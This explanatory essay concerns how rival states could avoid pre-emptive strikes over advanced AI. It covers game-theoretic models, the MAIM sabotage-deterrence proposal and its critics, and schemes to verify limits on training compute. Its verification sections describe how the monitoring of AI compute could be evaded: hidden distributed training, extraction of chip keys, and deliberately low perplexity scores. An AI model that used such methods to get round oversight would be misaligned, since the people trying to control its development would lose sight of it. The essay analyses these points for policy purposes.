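# Deterrence, verification and confidence-building as ways to avoid pre-emptive conflict over AI

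## Why fear of attack can lead rivals to strike first

States competing to build advanced AI may fear a rival's project so much that they attack it, even if neither government wants a conflict. The attack could be a cyberattack on a training run, sabotage inside a data centre or, at the extreme, a missile strike. Political scientists call this situation a Hobbesian trap, in which each side may attack because it fears that the other will attack first. Most writers have the United States and China in mind, and they borrow heavily from the theory of nuclear war, where strategists have worked on the same problem since the 1950s.

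### From Hobbes to the burglar downstairs

The trap is named after the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) gives three causes of quarrel among people who live without a government over them. Competition makes them attack for gain, and glory makes them attack for reputation. "Diffidence", an old word for distrust, makes them attack for safety, and this is the cause that can make peaceful people fight. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with the help of allies, so strength alone keeps nobody safe. Hobbes thinks the reasonable response is "anticipation", which means overpowering others until nobody is left who could endanger you. Because some people conquer for pleasure, he argues, those who would gladly stay within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone.

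Individuals can escape this danger by setting up a common power that keeps them all in awe, but governments have no such power above them. Hobbes describes kings in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought this less miserable than a war of individuals, because subjects can still work under their king's protection.

The American economist Thomas Schelling modelled this distrust mathematically. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He asked whether such fears can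 reinforce each other until two rational people shoot, even though the original temptation was too small to make either of them do it.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two states each decide whether to strike the other. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −10 |
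| State strikes | −4 | −7 |

Striking first is bad for the striker, which suffers the conflict and its consequences, but it is much better than letting the rival strike first. Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. A state that holds back has an expected payoff of −10p. A state that strikes has an expected payoff of −7p − 4(1 − p), or −4 − 3p. Striking is the better choice when −4 − 3p is greater than −10p, which happens when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

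Schelling states the general rule by comparing two mistakes. In this example, attacking a rival that would have held back lowers a state's payoff by 4. Failing to attack a rival that does strike lowers it by 3, from −7 to −10. The state should therefore attack if the odds that its rival will strike are higher than 4 to 3.

Schelling found that, for rational players, fear of being attacked adds nothing to the risk of war until the chance of an unprovoked attack passes a threshold, above which both sides are certain to strike. Suppose both states know that there is a 20% chance that either will attack through accident or madness. That is well below the 57% threshold, so neither has reason to strike in self-defence. Each knows this about the other, so neither has reason to fear a pre-emptive strike. If the chance is 60%, both states strike. They would do so even if only one of them faced odds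 that bad, because the other would expect its attack and strike too.

The gradual spiral returns if people shoot out of nervousness, because each side's nervousness then increases the other's. Schelling thought imperfect warning systems could also produce it. A system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and at any given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Real governments face both problems, so the all-or-nothing result probably understates their risk of a spiral.

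In the example as it stands, both states prefer peace to any other outcome, including a successful surprise attack. Schelling points out that if the householder and the burglar could talk and confirm that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. He adds that a state can even gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, because a rival with less to fear has less reason to strike first.

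### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

The numbers so far apply only to pre-emptive attacks, which a state launches because it thinks the other side is about to attack. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, even if that rival has no plan to attack anyone. Hobbes's "anticipation" covers both, but the two need different remedies.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that because war destroys things, there should always be some bargain that leaves both sides better off than fighting. He says rational states miss such bargains partly because they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. When Russia warned in July 1914 that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, German leaders discounted the warning because they knew Russia would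 want to sound resolute whether or not it meant to fight.

Fearon also argues that states may be unable to commit to a bargain even when they understand each other perfectly. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Expecting to meet repeatedly does not solve this, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

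Preventive war comes from a version of this problem that unfolds over time. Suppose one state is rising and will be much stronger next year. It would like to promise its declining rival that it won't exploit the new strength. But next year it will be able to demand more, the rival will have to give way, and nothing will hold the rising state to its word. It can offer concessions now, but at most it can give up everything in dispute this year, and that may be too little to make up for all the later years. In Fearon's model the declining state attacks when

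δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ (between 0 and 1) measures how much states care about the future. Roughly, a large enough shift in power makes war rational unless war is very costly. The declining state need not expect an attack at any point. What it fears, in Fearon's account, is the peace it will have to accept.

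Fearon thinks that preventive motives have mattered more in history than pre-emptive ones. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he finds no sign that they thought one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. German leaders did fear the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to keep its aims in the Balkans modest once it had grown. In his view, this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but it is hard to argue that it caused the war by itself. Fearon also finds it far-fetched that two states that both prefer peace to everything else would fail to settle matters by talking. Powell (2006) distinguishes preventive war from pre-emptive attack less sharply and sees the same basic mechanism in both.

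To add the preventive motive to the example, suppose that if nobody strikes, each state expects to lose 3 from the other's progress in AI. Holding back is now worth −10p − 3(1 − p), or −3 − 7p, while striking is still worth −4 − 3p. The threshold falls from 57% to 25%, so a state that puts the chance of a rival's attack between those two figures would now strike, when before it would have held back.

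If the expected loss is more than 4, a state does better by striking even at p = 0, when it is certain that its rival will not attack. Reassurance about the rival's intention to strike is then useless. If the loss is between 4 and 7 for both states, both strike and end up with −7, although both would have lost less if neither had struck. Talking alone does not solve this problem, which is the one the gunslingers face.

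### Why AI might make waiting look costly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give two reasons why a state might consider that loss very large. Both concern superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. First, a rival that built and controlled it might gain a strategic monopoly, the power to dominate all other states, including nuclear-armed ones. The rival might, for example, learn to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works. Second, the rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. A promise not to exploit a strategic monopoly would be extremely hard to believe, and for that reason *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts more weight on Fearon's commitment problem than on private information.

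Fearon doubts that the loss would be so large. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on the race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a general range of tasks. Fearon's paper argues that such AI is unlikely to free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because an attacker could not test a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements or other ways to deliver its weapons. His argument about capabilities seems strong, but Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and a mistaken belief that a rival is close to a disarming strike could be enough to prompt an attack. Better information should therefore reduce the pressure to strike first if Fearon is right, but it could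 increase that pressure if he is wrong.

### The American debate over China's bomb

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China could produce a weapon. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the episode from declassified documents. According to the head of his arms control agency, President Kennedy would think out loud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. He raised the problem of a nuclear China with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

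*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of documents, includes an April 1963 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff on how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons facilities. Later that year, CIA and Pentagon officials considered covert options, including a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

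State Department analyst Robert Johnson disagreed. He concluded in late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not pose a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. The following June he added that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme, and that China could rebuild it. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. They still hoped for joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador dismissed the idea ten days later. China exploded its first device on 16 October.

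In the example's terms, p was close to zero because China had no bomb with which to attack the United States. The pressure to strike came entirely from the expected harm of waiting, which Kennedy had rated very high before anyone had analysed it systematically. The analysis lowered that estimate and made a strike look more harmful. President Johnson's aversion to a war with China, the Soviet refusals and probably an election weeks away also held the United States back. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and that a nuclear China proved much more cautious than Kennedy had feared.

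American intelligence was also poor. In August 1964 the CIA expected no Chinese nuclear test before the end of the year and assumed that the bomb would use plutonium. The bomb used uranium from a plant that analysts had described as behind schedule. Anyone planning a strike would have had wrong information about what to destroy.

This one case offers only limited reassurance. The United States could risk waiting because its own nuclear forces would still deter China after the test. A state that expects a rival to gain a strategic monopoly cannot count on its own forces to deter that rival afterwards.

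### What an escape can change

In the version of the example with an expected loss of 3, the threshold is 25%, so both states attack if each puts the chance of a strike at 30%. Any of three changes could prevent this. If each state's estimate fell to 20%, both would hold back. If a state could withstand a rival's first strike with a loss of 8 instead of 10, it would gain less by striking first, and the threshold would rise to 50%. Reducing the expected loss from waiting to 1 would also raise the threshold to 50%. But a measure that helps in one of these ways can do harm in another. For example, a threat that persuades a rival to slow its AI work may also give that rival more reason to expect an attack.

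Writers on AI and security have proposed three main ways to keep rivals from striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If states expect rivals to disable any bid for AI dominance, they should not make one, and waiting becomes less dangerous. Others favour agreements that each side can check and confidence-building measures such as hotlines, to reduce fear of a strike and of what the rival is building. The third proposal combines restraint with resilience, the ability to survive and recover from an attack, so that a rival gains little by striking first.

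## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Deterrence needs less trust between rivals than verification or confidence-building, and it may already be at work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, developed the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In their view, it already exists by default between states that can sabotage each other's AI projects, without governments having to sign up to it.

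### Why a state would hold back

The argument starts from two dangers: a rival could gain a strategic monopoly through AI, or it could lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either would threaten a state's survival, so a government need not work out which is more likely before deciding that the rival must not finish its project.

They worry most about reaching superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and design the next generation. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

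Automating AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country would pull far ahead, because China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote and could very likely steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country with a lead of that size could pull far ahead by automating its research. If research ran ten times faster, six months of it would produce as much progress as five years at the normal speed.

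Projects on this scale are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and rivals could interfere during its long construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

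A single rival that feels threatened enough can probably disable a project aimed at AI dominance, so a government considering such a project has to worry about the most nervous of its capable rivals. If it expects to lose the project before completion, it has little reason to start. If every government reasons this way, no government will start such a project, and rivals won't need to attack.

### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

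Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, which rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacentres or their power plants to wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They want rivals to make these steps clear in advance, so that a government which discovers a cyberattack on an AI project can recognise it as a response to that project and not as the start of a war. They also want states to get better at such cyberattacks, so that no state has to choose between firing missiles at a project and letting it continue.

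The other measures borrow from the Cold War. The superpowers put missile silos far from large cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues would put large datacentres in remote places for the same reason. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, rivals should agree not to fortify their datacentres. Even a rumour of fortification could convince others that a bid for dominance had begun.

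The proposal therefore calls, oddly, for AI companies to be secure enough to keep out well-financed terrorists, but stops short of recommending defences that would defeat the best efforts of the most capable states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that this range is narrow, since security has to be good enough to stop theft by non-state groups and weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the work. It also asks whether repeated sabotage would stay possible, since the victim may learn from each attack and close another gap.

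Hendrycks and colleagues want enough transparency, including inspections, for a rival to tell a dangerous project from a datacentre that runs ordinary consumer services. They also want to stop AI chip smuggling, because deterrence does little against extremists who don't care what they lose. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. In their best case, richer and less hostile powers would eventually allow a slow recursion under joint supervision, with agreed shares of the benefits.

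### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under Mutual Assured Destruction, a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker. The threat works only if the victim still has weapons, knows who attacked and can get those weapons past the attacker's defenses. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including those three. They argue that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the rest.

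Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A rival disables the project before the danger fully develops, so it does not have to suffer an attack first. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage pre-emption, but much of it would be preventive in the terms used earlier. MAIM is supposed to keep the peace through the same motive that Fearon blamed for wars between rising and declining powers.

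They also argue that the saboteur's identity doesn't matter, since a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would wreck it.

The point about retaliation seems right, but the one about attribution is weaker, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use mild attacks to signal growing discomfort. The victim of an anonymous attack cannot learn from it which state is uncomfortable or what would satisfy that state.

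### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney worry mainly that other threats could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to disable an American project might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The United States could also reject a sabotage regime by promising massive retaliation for any attack, hardening its datacentres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a sabotage regime without clear rules.

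Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They concede that few people see it this way yet, since training a large model is normal business today and bombing a datacentre is not. But they expect norms to change as security officials grasp the stakes, and they compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

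That may happen, but it doesn't remove the risk of nuclear retaliation. Elsewhere in the essay, Hendrycks and Khoja cite American hints of a nuclear response to cyberattacks as an example of successful deterrence, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. If those hints protect the grid, they may also protect datacentres, which would make the threat of sabotage less believable.

### Whether sabotage costs enough

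In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from April 2025, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would disrupt AI projects enough to deter states from pursuing them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.) He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeded. Sabotage is a form of denial, but developers can recover from it by restoring an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both kept going more slowly, though he admits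 that this is a small sample.

Partial denial may not be enough to deter a government, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the government and a failed bid for it is worth −10. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project permanently, the bid is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, and the government goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than about 91% of the time to deter it. If wider punishment lowered the value of failure to −50, the bid would be worth −20. Abecassis therefore expects that a state that really wanted to deter its rival would have to threaten more than the AI project, which would carry a much higher risk of escalation. Critics at the research institute RAND add that a government that stops voluntarily loses its project anyway, so it has little to lose by trying.

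The prize may be worth much less than 100, though. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a full-speed recursion would likely end in loss of control. If a government put the chance of that at one half and valued it at −100, the expected prize would be zero and the government would not need to be deterred. The threat of sabotage matters for leaders who are confident of keeping control, or who would accept a double-digit percentage risk of catastrophe rather than fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a race would produce such leaders. They contrast these leaders with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

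Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't give up. If rivals tie the severest responses to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, that state has a reason to choose safer ones. It also has to spend research money on protection, and if it refuses all talks and fortifies its datacentres, others learn what it intends. They don't believe a state would continue once it expected all this. If it did, the race would be slower, with repeated sabotage, which is roughly what Abecassis saw in the exercises. The sabotage would delay the state, but each attack could also spread the conflict.

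### Whether anyone can see the line in time

AI improves a little at a time, so a crossed line is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work even without precise ones. Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable" every day, and rivals can keep discussing what they would not accept. If talks fail, a state can use a mild early attack to signal that its rival has gone too far.

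The power grid, their other example of a vague line that works, is not a close match, because a blackout would be obvious even though nobody knows exactly how bad an attack on the grid would have to be to bring a military response. A government might not know that a recursion had begun in another country, or even in its own.

A rival might also find out too late. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could finish before rivals could identify it and respond. Barnett and Scher say rivals have to detect and stop the work in less than the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes two months, a decision one month and sabotage another, a recursion that takes a year leaves eight months to spare, and one that takes six weeks finishes before rivals detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion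 taking months to years. If those projections turn out wrong, the two would use better transparency to enforce an earlier line.

### Where a recursion would begin

Current practice gives some idea of how hard it would be to place the line. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people were still supervising the work, so Campbell (2026) had some reason to put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

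This is not a recursion as *Superintelligence Strategy* defines it, because the research is not fully autonomous. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI was mainly helping human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

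Drawing the line at or near 100%, where people are no longer involved, fits the definition but leaves the least time to react, and a company could stay just below it by keeping a few people to approve what the AI systems had already decided. How soon anyone would get there is very uncertain. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would be about 51% in February 2027 and would reach 100% around the start of 2028. If the odds (the AI-led share divided by the rest) kept multiplying at the same rate, the share would already be above 90% in February 2027. Two data points can't show which projection is closer, or whether either is close, but a government that planned for the first and got the second would lose most of its warning time.

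A line at 50% would give more warning, but 50% is arbitrary. The share of work led by AI depends on how a company divides its work into tasks and who judges which of them the AI led. A company that feared sabotage would have a strong reason to count in a way that kept its share below the line.

Rivals could instead draw the line at a rate of progress, which is closer to what they fear. METR estimates, according to Globaia, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. But METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, so if the red line were a doubling, nobody could tell from this estimate whether Anthropic had crossed it.

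METR had unusually good access, including internal data and staff interviews. Even so, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Foreign spies who stole the same documents would face the same ambiguity, with less chance to ask questions. Public test scores won't help much either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this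 takes evidence from inside the companies.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. Other states could monitor these far more easily than the division of labour in a research team. But such a line would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI. It would also prohibit much of what American and Chinese companies are already doing, so threatening to enforce it would mean demanding that a rival give up something it already has. A compromise might be to monitor how much compute a company allocates to its own AI research, since thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock would need a great deal of it. Anthropic's proposed measurements include the allocation of compute, but a rival would still need a way to check the figures.

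Abecassis thinks this argument is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state can't see the activity it is threatening to punish, so its threat isn't credible. It could threaten unrelated targets until its rival allowed inspections, but he expects states to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals would accept mutual visibility because both would be worse off in a blind race that each treated as an emergency. They also think that without such pressure no state would hurry to let inspectors in. Anthropic did publish its figures without a foreign threat, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. But the company would be inviting those evaluators itself, and the Chinese government would have little reason to stake its security on their reports.

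## The case for verification and confidence-building

Supporters of verification want an agreement that lets each government check the other with its own people and instruments. If a government can see that its rival has not begun a dangerous project, or expects to notice in time when it does, waiting looks less risky. The government also has less reason to think the rival is frightened enough to attack.

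*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a modest verification agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute, and could then proceed under monitoring. Failing to declare such a run would break the agreement. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match.

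Such a deal gives both sides warning without making either stop. Daley thinks it is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that expected one would give away its advantage by announcing its plans, and verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. This condition is awkward because a lasting monopoly is what Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. A leading state might still join if it feared sabotage or loss of control, or was unsure how long it would stay ahead.

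### Checking a limit on training runs

Suppose the agreement covers runs of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a number chosen for illustration. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Reaching the limit in 100 days would take about 289,000 of these chips and roughly 400 megawatts of power, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. Newer chips would reduce both figures. A cheat with only 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the limit.

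Inspectors would start by counting chips, which is easier than it sounds because very few factories can make the best ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential design for monitoring compute, proposed watching the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. But any count would be incomplete from the start because of smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those were all as good as H100s and sat in one place, they could finish the run in about seven months. China also makes its own chips, and outsiders would need Chinese cooperation to count them. Manufacturers keep sales records and governments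 license exports, but the two countries have no shared register.

The next check is whether the chips are where their owners say they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes a method based on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, or about 1,000 if the signal travelled through optical fibre. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up. The method would expose a chip that had moved to another continent. It fails if someone copies the key out of the chip, and it cannot show what the chip is computing.

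This technology exists in part. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have made location checks compulsory for advanced chips exported from the United States. Both are meant to stop smuggling rather than provide mutual reassurance. They would help Washington find American chips in China but would not give Beijing information about chips in the United States.

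Finding out what the chips have computed is harder. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developer also keeps a record of each training run. Inspectors pick chips at random, ask the developer which run produced the snapshots, and repeat parts of that run to see whether they get the same weights. If a developer secretly used 10% of the chips at a site, inspectors who checked 50 of them would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one that had taken part. If it used 1%, their chance would fall to about 40%, and they would have to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. The method is still largely a research programme. One difficulty is that honestly repeating a training step can give slightly different results, and this variation could hide some cheating.

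Inspectors on site could count the machines, look for unexplained cables and confirm that nobody had swapped the monitored chips for others, but they would see only the places they were allowed to visit. Arms control offers plenty of experience with such visits, but the United States and China have no arrangement for inspecting each other's datacentres. They could also disagree over the number of visits. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

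Finding undeclared sites depends on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. A 400-megawatt datacentre needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, but a datacentre with 10,000 H100 chips needs only about 14 megawatts and could pass for a factory. Developers can also spread a training run over several smaller sites. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on eight separate groups of machines that exchanged 500 times less data than usual, with no loss of quality, although the model was small.

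People have exposed secret weapons programmes before, sometimes very late. An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while it was still under construction. But the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for more than fifteen years after signing the treaty that banned it, and Western governments grasped its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Intelligence services and whistleblowers are the part of the verification system that exists today, but there is no guarantee that they will be quick.

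In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose using six checks at once because each has weaknesses. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each check had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the three that rely on people. Real checks would not be fully independent, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably also pressure the technicians who maintain the devices. Baker and colleagues say that some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against serious attack. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful and think states could verify many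 kinds of agreement without speculative technical advances.

### Monitors built into the hardware

The most ambitious proposal would build much of this checking into the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose pairing AI chips with a second processor that monitors their use, and sealing both in an enclosure that protects against tampering. The monitor could confirm that a run stayed under the limit without revealing the model or its data. Its design would be public, and its rules could change as the parties updated their agreement.

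The chip's owner has a motive to break the seal, and may be a government with good laboratories and plenty of time. For *TEE.fail*, Jalen Chuang and colleagues (2025) spent less than $1,000 building a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys can forge the certificates a machine uses to prove that it is running approved software, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips. Petrie and colleagues' enclosure is meant to prevent this sort of physical access, but it would have to withstand attackers with far more money than a university team.

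A monitoring system also has to keep secrets from the people who rely on it. Even a bare log of chip use reveals to a rival how large a project is and when it speeds up, and some of the chips may be doing military work. Shavit and Baker's team would therefore both repeat parts of the computation in a facility that both sides trust, so that inspectors learn only whether the computation matched the declaration. Somebody would have to build that facility, and each side would want to be sure the other had not bugged it.

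Distrust of foreign chips has already caused a dispute. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. An American monitor inside an American chip would raise the same suspicion, and it would cover a shrinking share of China's compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Separate monitoring devices look more promising. Inspectors could attach a simple recorder to the network cables between chips without having to trust the chipmaker, and both governments could take spare recorders apart to check them.

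Some monitor designs could block forbidden runs as well as report them. Anyone who stole or misused the keys to such a monitor could shut down a country's AI, which would give a rival a very attractive first strike. A monitor that can only observe therefore seems much safer for avoiding pre-emptive conflict.

### What the limit should measure

Compute is a popular measure because outsiders can estimate it from chips, electricity and time, but it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, and the cheat with 10,000 H100s would need one year instead of eight. The limit would have to keep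 falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or run it for longer on each answer, and a limit on the main run covers neither.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different measure on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments it is

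perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Better predictors score lower, so a limit would be a floor that models may not go below.

Perplexity measures ability more directly than compute does, and it automatically accounts for better algorithms. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A company could then make a model much more capable without breaching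 the limit.

The gaming problem looks worse between rival states. A company that wants a high test score has to produce a good model, but a state hiding its progress wants a low score, which is easy to arrange. Inspectors would also need to run the model themselves on text it had not seen, and to know that the developer was not keeping a better one elsewhere. Chips and power stations are harder to disguise than a model's abilities. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. In an international agreement, that would mean using compute to decide which projects inspectors visit, and tests of ability, perhaps including perplexity, to decide what happens next.

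### Whether AI lies in a dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that better instruments would be enough. Their paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains the record of arms control by how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely if the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals many other secrets if the technology is used everywhere. When both conditions hold, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating is too revealing to accept, and the technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for cooperation. They place AI in this zone. The same model can help a bank or plan an air campaign, and inspectors who studied it could learn about both.

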